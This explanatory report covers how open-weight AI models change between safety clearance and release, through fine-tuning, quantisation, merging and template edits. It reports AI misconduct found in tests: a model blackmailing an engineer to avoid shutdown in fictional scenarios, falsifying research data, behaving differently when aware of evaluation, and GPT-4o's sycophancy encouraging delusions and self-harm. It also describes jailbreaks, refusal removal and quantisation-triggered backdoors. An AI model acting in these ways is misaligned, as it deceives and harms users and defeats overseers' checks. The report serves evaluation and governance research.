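# Re-evaluating an AI model that changes after clearance and before its weights are published

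## What can change between a model's clearance and the publication of its weights?

The developer of an open-weight AI model puts its weights online, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Before publication, outside testers may examine the model for dangerous abilities, and under some proposals a public body would then decide whether the developer may release it. Developers often keep working on a model after the tests, so the published version can differ from the tested one. Any rule for releasing such models therefore has to specify how to detect changes and when they require another review.

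### Weights, checkpoints and release bundles

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Two checkpoints can share a name and design but differ in nearly every weight.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access that companies can give to a finished checkpoint. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, as with most commercial chatbots. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights themselves. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and training code.

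Weights need other files to run, so a developer publishes them in a release bundle. The bundle also contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces that the model can process, and a configuration file with the model's dimensions and default settings. It includes a chat template, which puts markers around each turn of a conversation to separate the user's words from the operator's instructions, and usually some code.

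### Evaluation and clearance

Evaluation means testing a checkpoint to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from before February 2025, describes the routine of the British government's testers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results look worrying, staff spend another week or two trying by hand to draw out more of the model's ability. The deepest round, in which domain experts attack the model, can last several weeks.

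Developers would rather not wait that long. The institute has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that are "sufficiently similar" to the final one. It called the definition of similarity an open scientific question.

Clearance is a decision, made after evaluation, that a developer may release a model. It applies to one exact version, called the cleared checkpoint. For AI, clearance is mostly a proposal, and the institute thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the voluntary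 tests in August 2026. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Official testing can also come too late to affect a release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026. Z.ai had published the weights 22 days earlier.

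Z.ai did leave a gap with its next model, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Tse, Galeev and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, cite the release as an example of staged access in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The two weeks were for "security hardening" as well as testing, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, so the company planned to test the model and strengthen its protections in the same period.

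The weights went online on 28 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, an article for a German trade site, points out that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, lists the same score as on launch day, 84.5, for CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. It dates another result to 14 August and does not mention the hardening. The card does not show whether the hardening left the score unchanged, never altered the weights, or came after the score was measured.

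### The usual late changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset. The developer supplies examples of the desired behaviour, and training adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. A team might do this in the last weeks before publication because the model answers badly in one language or ignores a format that customers need. The same weights support many abilities, so changing them for one purpose can affect others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour.

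Later training can also make a model much more capable. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from the training Z.ai did on top of it. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The two releases were two months apart, so a week of fine-tuning is unlikely to produce as large a gain. Still, a reviewer can infer very little about whether a model's abilities have changed from a developer's assurance that the base model has not.

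A safety patch is a late change meant to remove a dangerous or unwanted behaviour, often through a short fine-tune. Evaluation can prompt such patches. The AI Security Institute lists among the benefits of outside testing that developers can improve their safeguards after learning which attacks worked and which harmful requests the model fulfilled. This complicates a clearance rule, because successful testing gives the developer a good reason to replace the checkpoint that the testers examined.

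Merging combines several checkpoints by arithmetic on their weights. In the simplest version the developer takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_merged = α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the values of the same weight in the two source checkpoints, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the mix. Merging is attractive because it avoids another training run. If one team has tuned a checkpoint for programming and another team has tuned one for refusing harmful requests, an average may keep much of both. Test results for the two sources are only indirect evidence about the merged model, since its weights match neither.

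Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Suppose a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, and the developer stores each one in four bits, which can represent 16 values. If those values are spread evenly over the range, they are about 0.133 apart. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value, so weights of 0.70 and 0.78 both become 0.733.

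Quantisation makes a model's file much smaller. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, which fill 1,508 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Cornelißen lists smaller versions of 801, 467 and, at the most aggressive setting, 217 gigabytes. The 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. Other people made those versions from the published weights, and the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face lists 37 quantised variants. A developer can also quantise a model before publication to save space. The published file then holds different numbers from the file the testers had, although nobody has trained the model further.

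Developers can change the tokenizer, chat template or configuration without changing the weights. Most of these edits fix mistakes. For example, a tokenizer file may lack a marker used in training, or a chat template may omit the marker that ends the user's turn. The model then receives conversations in a format it wasn't trained on. A configuration file may also allow longer inputs than the model can handle.

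Test scores depend on such details, even though these changes look like clerical corrections. GLM-5.3, for example, has a setting for how much reasoning the model does before it answers, which can be low, high or max. The default is max, and Z.ai tells users on the *GLM-5.3* card to keep it there when reproducing its benchmark results. If the company changed the default to low, all 753 billion weights would stay the same, but most users would run the model under conditions to which the published scores do not apply.

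### Why the interval matters more for open weights

Companies also make all of these changes to hosted models, where they can undo a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and reported that it encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

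Hosting sites can delete a model's files, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but deletion does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot install a fix for all users at once, as the operator of a hosted model can. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in one month.

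*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every action before release matters more because release is irreversible. Developers have a strong reason to keep changing the model in the last days before publication, since this is their final chance to get a fix to every user. But it is also the final chance for anyone to catch a change that went wrong.

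Anyone can alter a model once its weights are published, so one could object that the exact published version hardly matters. This objection holds for refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that users can bypass built-in safeguards through fine-tuning, and a determined attacker will remove refusals no matter when the developer trained them. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, as well as how the model behaves as released.

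The objection is much weaker for other properties. In the same framework, ordinary users run the weights they download without modifying them. A late change that adds a dangerous ability saves attackers the work of adding it themselves. Flaws in a popular model also pass into the products that other companies build on it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to publish an open-weight model in mid-June, and a reviewing body clears checkpoint A on June 1.

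| Date | Event | Version | What differs from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Reviewers clear the model | A | |
| 8 June | The company fine-tunes the model to improve its refusals | B | The weights |
| 10 June | The company quantises the model | C | The weights, now at lower precision |
| 12 June | The company corrects the chat template | D | The chat template only |
| 15 June | The company publishes the model | D | Nothing |

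Each change has a legitimate reason, and nobody at the company has tried to deceive anyone. But the public downloads D, which no outsider has tested. There is no time to test it, because publication comes three days after the template is corrected and even the lightest round at the AI Security Institute takes one to two weeks. If testing had to restart after every change, the company would either publish weeks late or stop making changes. If it stopped making changes, the public would get A, whose refusals the company already considers too weak.

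### Identity and materiality

A reviewer who looks at D has to decide whether it is the same model as A and, if it is not, whether the difference matters.

The first question is whether the files still match the cleared ones bit for bit. A reviewer can answer it by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files, but has to choose which files to compare. C and D have identical weights, so comparing only the weights would show no change, while comparing the whole release bundle would reveal the new template.

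The second question is whether a change is material, meaning large or risky enough to require a new review. Answering it takes a judgement about the model's behaviour, which the number of altered bits predicts poorly. Quantisation can rewrite almost every weight but barely change the model's answers. The template correction, which touches a few lines of text, could affect every conversation with the model.

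Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected parts whenever there is a material change to the training data, the post-training methods, the architecture, the tools and agent abilities, or the mode of release. B might fall under post-training. C and D don't fit well under any of these headings, and the framework mentions quantisation and merging only as changes that other people may make to the weights after release.

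The choice of baseline also matters. D differs from C only in its corrected template, but it differs from A in its refusal training and the rounding of its weights as well. Those last two changes could interact, because the rounding might erase part of the small shifts that the refusal training made. A reviewer who approved B for its better refusals, then accepted C and D as technical steps without further scrutiny, would not find out whether this had happened.

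## Have released models differed from the ones that were tested?

Some released models have differed from the versions that were tested, and in most known cases the developer disclosed the difference. The evidence comes mainly from system cards, in which companies describe a new model and the tests that informed its release. Most of it concerns hosted models, mostly OpenAI's.

### GPT-4.5 and o1

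OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days. OpenAI (2025) discloses this in the model's system card but does not explain there how that checkpoint differed from the released model. METR briefly tested how well the model could work by itself and estimated that it could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI also showed METR some of its internal results, which seemed consistent with METR's measurements.

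OpenAI ran automated tests for catastrophic risks throughout training, including a final round on the launched model. The released version was therefore checked for those risks, but OpenAI ran this last check itself and used only automated tests.

More is on record about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, because readers noticed that it did worse on several tests than o1-preview, the early version that had been out since September. OpenAI's original *o1 System Card* (2024) presented its results as applying to the whole o1 family and added that the production model's scores might "vary slightly".

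The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, collected the exchange that followed. The analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and suspected heavy quantisation or shorter thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better. On 11 December, thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and two days later he had no substantive answer.

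On 19 December, OpenAI (2024) added a list of checkpoints to the card. The company had tested the version released on 5 December for refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and other everyday safety problems. It had used a "near-final" checkpoint for external red teaming, in which outside experts attack the model, and for its preparedness evaluations, which cover catastrophic risks such as hacking and biological weapons. METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, and it noted that the card did not cover that version.

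The list showed that thezvi had guessed wrong twice. He had assumed that the refusal scores came from an old checkpoint, but they came from the release. He had also assumed that METR had probably tested the final model, but it had not. He had read the card line by line and still could not work out which version produced which result.

OpenAI described the changes to o1 after the near-final checkpoint as incremental. It said the base model stayed the same and further training made o1 better at following instructions and using the requested format. The company concluded that its earlier results for catastrophic risks still applied, but gave no figures to support this.

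Poor instruction-following had lowered the test scores. In one set of preparedness tests, the model had to break into deliberately vulnerable computer systems. The near-final o1 completed 13% of the college-level exercises, compared with 25% for o1-preview, and OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model used its tools incorrectly.

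The American and British AI safety institutes (now CAISI and the AI Security Institute) found similar faults when they tested o1 together before its release. Their summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, describes problems with tool use and output formatting in the version they received. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. With these changes, o1 solved 45% of the tasks in the American hacking tests, while the best comparison model solved 35%. But in the British tests at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. The institutes cautioned that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

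OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right anyway. It rated o1's hacking ability as low and had given the same rating to o1-preview, which followed instructions better and scored higher. A modest improvement in o1 would probably not have changed the rating. But that inference depends on the comparison with o1-preview, and a developer will not always have a similar model without the fault.

### Are near-final checkpoints good enough stand-ins?

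The practice drew wider criticism in April 2025, when Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces her article. According to her sources, some testers had less than a week to test o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model. GPT-4's testers had been given six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

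Criddle also reported concern that OpenAI was testing earlier checkpoints and then updating them before release. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the launched models. The article contains no measurements that would show whether they were.

There are good reasons to test an earlier checkpoint. Outside testers get more time before launch if they start on an unfinished version. Test results also vary for reasons unrelated to the weights, so a small difference between two checkpoints may matter less than a badly chosen prompt. In the o1 exchange, Roon also argued that OpenAI uses preparedness evaluations to certify that a model is not dangerous, more than to measure exactly how capable it is. If a near-final checkpoint falls far short of a danger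 threshold, a slightly better release will fall short too.

That last argument works only when the margin is wide. Developers make late changes to improve a model, so the tested version is usually weaker than the released one. OpenAI treats its preparedness results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but thezvi objected that someone deciding whether a release is safe needs an upper bound. He worried that the same mistakes could lead a company to rate a future model as medium risk when its true level was high. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy a medium-risk model but not a high-risk one.

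"Basically identical" also doesn't specify whether the versions differ in the one skill that limited the test scores, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. Two checkpoints can be very similar overall and still differ in that skill, as happened with o1. A developer can reduce this risk with fairly little effort by repeating its automated tests on the final version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. These tests would not replace weeks of work by human experts, but they could show whether the experts' results need another look.

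Criddle also described a much looser substitution. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models for dangerous tasks, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of them, but had done so only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a reviewer who had results only from an older model would have to guess at one of the main risks of release.

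### Which versions do outside testers get?

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* lists a near-final checkpoint among the tested versions. Anthropic also said that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested a "near-final model", according to a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles statements about more recent models from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries could contain mistakes. The first four rows below come from that compilation, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

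| Model and release | Outside tester | Version tested | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Pre-release access, with the first checkpoint on 10 July | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AI Security Institute | An early snapshot, received on 22 September | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, received on 24 and 26 January | Not stated |
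| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | Eight days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | A "near-final, representative version" | Three days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoints, one of them built not to refuse requests | Not stated |

Testers who get access shortly before launch may still not receive the final model. The British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, and Anthropic described that version as an early snapshot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

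The word "representative" in the Astra card is hard to evaluate because OpenAI's summary of Apollo's work does not explain how the company compared the two versions. Apollo's results looked encouraging. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. A late change to the model's training could in principle alter such a rate. Testing the exact release version would have removed that doubt but not two larger ones. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in about half of the samples, and the testers had only three days. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

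SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a version of Astra that was deliberately different from the released one. Refusals to answer dangerous questions hide the extent of a model's knowledge, so OpenAI supplied a "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual refusals. This version reproduced biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their original performance, on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can strip refusals out of a model with open weights, so testing a variant like this may reveal more about the danger than testing the published version. A clearance rule should therefore let reviewers examine variants, as long as the record identifies each one and its relation to the release.

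### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores, which companies publish to show how capable a model is, provide further cases. Although they are not safety reviews, they are relevant because they involve the same problem of matching a result to a version, and because competitors and journalists scrutinise them closely.

According to reports in 2025, Meta boosted the scores of its open-weight model Llama 4 by using results from an internal version instead of the one it was releasing. Meta denied this. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*), which casts doubt on the denial. If the reports were right, people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model from the one that produced the advertised scores.

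Forlini also compared archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September 2026 post announcing GPT-6 Astra. The post initially listed Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented facts, as 4.2%. A few hours later the figure was 2%, and by the following evening it was 4.2% again. To explain the changes, OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact checkpoint, the software around the model and the test run. Forlini reports no evidence that OpenAI replaced Astra's weights.

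Changing only the settings could move a score much further than that. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set, according to the benchmark's creators. A record of which checkpoint passed would not show these differences, just as it would not show GLM-5.3's reasoning setting.

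Scores can also change because a test was set up incorrectly. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that checkpoints and settings typically still change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies that revise a score to report what changed in the assessment.

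### Why these cases give no rate

All of these mismatches became public because a developer disclosed them or an outsider noticed something strange, so they do not show how often released models differ from tested ones. OpenAI may appear often among them partly because it tends to name its checkpoints. Readers cannot spot a mismatch when a company publishes all its results under a single model name.

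Anyone can download and test the published version of an open-weight model, but the evaluated checkpoint usually stays with the developer. Without both versions to compare, outsiders cannot tell whether the security hardening changed GLM-5.3.

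## How much can a small late change alter a model?

Researchers who have both versions of a model can test them side by side. Much of this work since 2025 has used small open-weight models, which take little compute to retrain. Brief training on one narrow subject changed a model's answers to unrelated questions in some experiments, while far more training changed surprisingly little in others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

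In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Matched control datasets did not have this effect, according to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), so practice at writing code was not enough to cause it.

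Later experiments produced the effect with very small adapters. An adapter is a set of extra numbers that a developer trains while leaving the original weights frozen, and can add to them afterwards. In the common design called LoRA, the addition is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

Suppose W, one of the model's weight matrices, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the smallest setting, A is a single column and B is a single row, so the developer trains only 8,192 numbers. But the product of A and B is the same size as W, and adding it to W can change all 16.8 million weights. The developer could therefore truthfully describe the update as tiny or as a change to the whole matrix.

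Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that one rank-1 adapter could cause emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model with about 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another AI model score the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers jumped soon after this training began.

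Repairing the model at first seemed even easier. After training on 40 examples of sound advice, it gave few misaligned answers, even when the researchers resumed training on risky advice. But the sound answers in the dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. The length of the training answers therefore affected whether the patch seemed to work, though few developers would think to report it as relevant to safety. Rao and colleagues concluded that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers had claimed.

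A standard jailbreak benchmark gave no strong sign of the problem. The fine-tuned model answered harmless questions in harmful ways but responded to harmful requests much as before. A reviewer who repeated only the refusal tests would probably have passed the model.

These experiments need little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end chip. The experimenters used identical settings for the fine-tuning that misaligned a model and the fine-tuning meant to repair it, so a log of the compute, adapter size and training settings would not have distinguished the two.

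The subject of the data isn't a reliable guide to a change's effects either. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, and paired them with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. After such narrow fine-tuning, a model could score 73 out of 100 for harmlessness on one question and 99 on another, so a short re-test could easily miss the problem.

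### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken a model's safety training somewhat. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Ordinary adapter training substantially weakened their safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful examples did.

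The same paper proposes a training method designed to preserve the model's internal refusal signals. Models trained this way kept much more of their safety behaviour and still performed competitively at maths. Two updates that teach the same skill from the same problems can therefore have quite different side effects.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the choice of harmless examples also matters. The paper itself studies when training a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. This training resembles an ordinary late fix, because a developer may find shortly before release that a model refuses too many harmless requests.

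*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that refusals depend on an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests towards a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this routing. That would explain both the fragility of refusals and why developers can recover lost ones.

### Quantisation at equal distance

Evaluators usually test a chat model at full precision, but many people run four-bit copies on laptops and phones. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their four-bit copies. One test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. A second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, and the models wrote their replies from the beginning.

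Quantisation changed two of the three models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, according to an AI judge. The increase was 19.4 percentage points based on human labels, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more innocent requests written in the same style. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

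Kaya then checked whether any change of the same size would have done this. If W is the original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantised model has the weights W + E. Kaya built a mirror version, W − E, which is equally far from the original in the opposite direction. Kaya also built six random versions by either shuffling the errors or replacing them with noise of equal size.

| Version of the weights | Distance from the original | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
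|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit | Much smaller | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Four-bit (W + E) | ‖E‖ | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Mirror (W − E) | ‖E‖ | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of six random versions | ‖E‖ | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

Distance cannot explain the differences between the last three rows. Neither mirror result was statistically significant by itself, but each differed clearly from the result for the real four-bit version. The random averages also hide wide variation, with individual random versions of Llama changing its compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that generic disturbances, such as quantisation or noise in the weights, may be enough to degrade safety behaviour. Kaya's experiment suggests that such disturbances can change safety behaviour, but that their size does not determine the direction of the change.

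Eight-bit rounding barely changed the overall rates, although it reworded most of the replies in the first test and reversed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that a release has become more or less safe, so a reviewer has to compare rates over many prompts.

A routine quality check could have missed the shifts too. Kaya measured how well each version predicted the original model's answers to harmless prompts. One four-bit format, MXFP4, scored worst in all three models but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations. Another format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model, although it uses as many bits per weight as a version that shifted Qwen2.5-3B.

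The study covers only small models, and Kaya was the sole human annotator. Other audits that Kaya cites disagree with one another. In one, some quantised versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M version changed them by more than 3. Kaya also cites demonstrations that an attacker can construct weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised, so a clean result for the original does not rule out bad behaviour in a quantised version.

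### Merges, templates and settings

Kaya's experiment includes a simple merge, made to halve the rounding error. Its weights, W + ½E, are the equal average of the original model and its four-bit copy. For Llama, the merged model complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often than the original, a little over half of the four-bit copy's shift. Its predictions on harmless text hardly changed.

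The merged model's behaviour fell between that of its two source models, as a developer would hope. But those two models were nearly identical, unlike checkpoints fine-tuned for different skills.

A chat template controls the text just before a model's first word, and that text can affect whether a test detects a change in the weights. When Llama wrote its replies from the first word, the original and the four-bit version differed by 10.3 points on the jailbreak prompts. When every reply was made to begin with "Sure, here is", the difference fell to 1.3 points and was no longer significant. Kaya also had to hold the date in Llama's standard template constant to keep the runs comparable.

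In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional chance to sabotage research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt called the AI by a name other than Claude. This is an indirect test of a template change, since the researchers did not swap one release template for another, but it suggests that a correction of a few lines deserves at least a quick re-test.

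Default settings can matter in the same way. One is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which a modest change from the default temperature turned a refusal into an answer, though a single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a change that seems minor can get through a company's whole review. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The adjustments in this update were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

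One of the adjustments added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Each adjustment had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

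Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of subjects such as maths, coding and personality found no general problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The tests that could block a launch mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users, and none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users had responded well.

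OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 25 April. ChatGPT then praised almost any idea from users and supported even delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

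Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, a process that took around 24 hours. Both remedies depended on OpenAI hosting the model.

OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update" and so didn't announce it in advance. The company gives no figure for the compute used or the distance between the two versions, so we can't tell from this case whether the change was technically small. But OpenAI misjudged its effect despite having both versions and being able to test them freely.

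### Small updates and capabilities

A tiny update can bring out a capability as well as an unwanted behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed an adapter that shares a few trained numbers across the whole model. They added 13 such numbers, totalling 26 bytes, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights instead raised it to 55.2%.

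The size of the gain is uncertain, because the untrained model's scores come from another group's work and the paper gives two baselines for GSM8K, 76% and 88.2%. The 13 numbers add 15 points to the lower baseline but less than 4 to the higher one. The 26 bytes are also unlikely to contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning generally amplifies abilities a model already has, and Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems earlier.

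With 13 trained parameters, the model reached 91% on GSM8K under reinforcement learning. When the researchers had it imitate worked answers instead, it reached only 83%, a much smaller gain. Training more parameters did not always help much. A smaller Qwen model averaged 45.0% after an update of 252 parameters and 45.2% after one of 8,064.

Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the available improvement. If that holds beyond maths, a fixed limit on the number of trained parameters would allow more powerful changes as models grow.

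### Long training with narrow effects

In one example from Anthropic's own safety training, by contrast, a lot of training had only a modest effect. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, totalling 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

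Training on better answers to the same sort of scenario was much more effective, and when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate of misalignment on the test fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. A safety patch of this kind can make a model look repaired on the test that exposed the fault without fixing the wider problem.

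The researchers got better results with a dataset quite unlike the test, in which users facing ethical dilemmas ask Claude for advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the improvement from about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an audit of its general behaviour. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer in the data to fit Anthropic's principles more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

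Improving a model's behaviour broadly is still hard. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*). Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A reviewer therefore cannot assume from the experiments on emergent misalignment that every late fine-tune will change a model's behaviour broadly.

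### When size does predict the effect

The number of examples, the compute and the distance between two sets of weights measure how much a developer did to a model. When updates are of different kinds, these measures are poor guides to how much each update changed the model's behaviour. The comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens and Kaya's equally distant versions of Llama are hard to explain otherwise.

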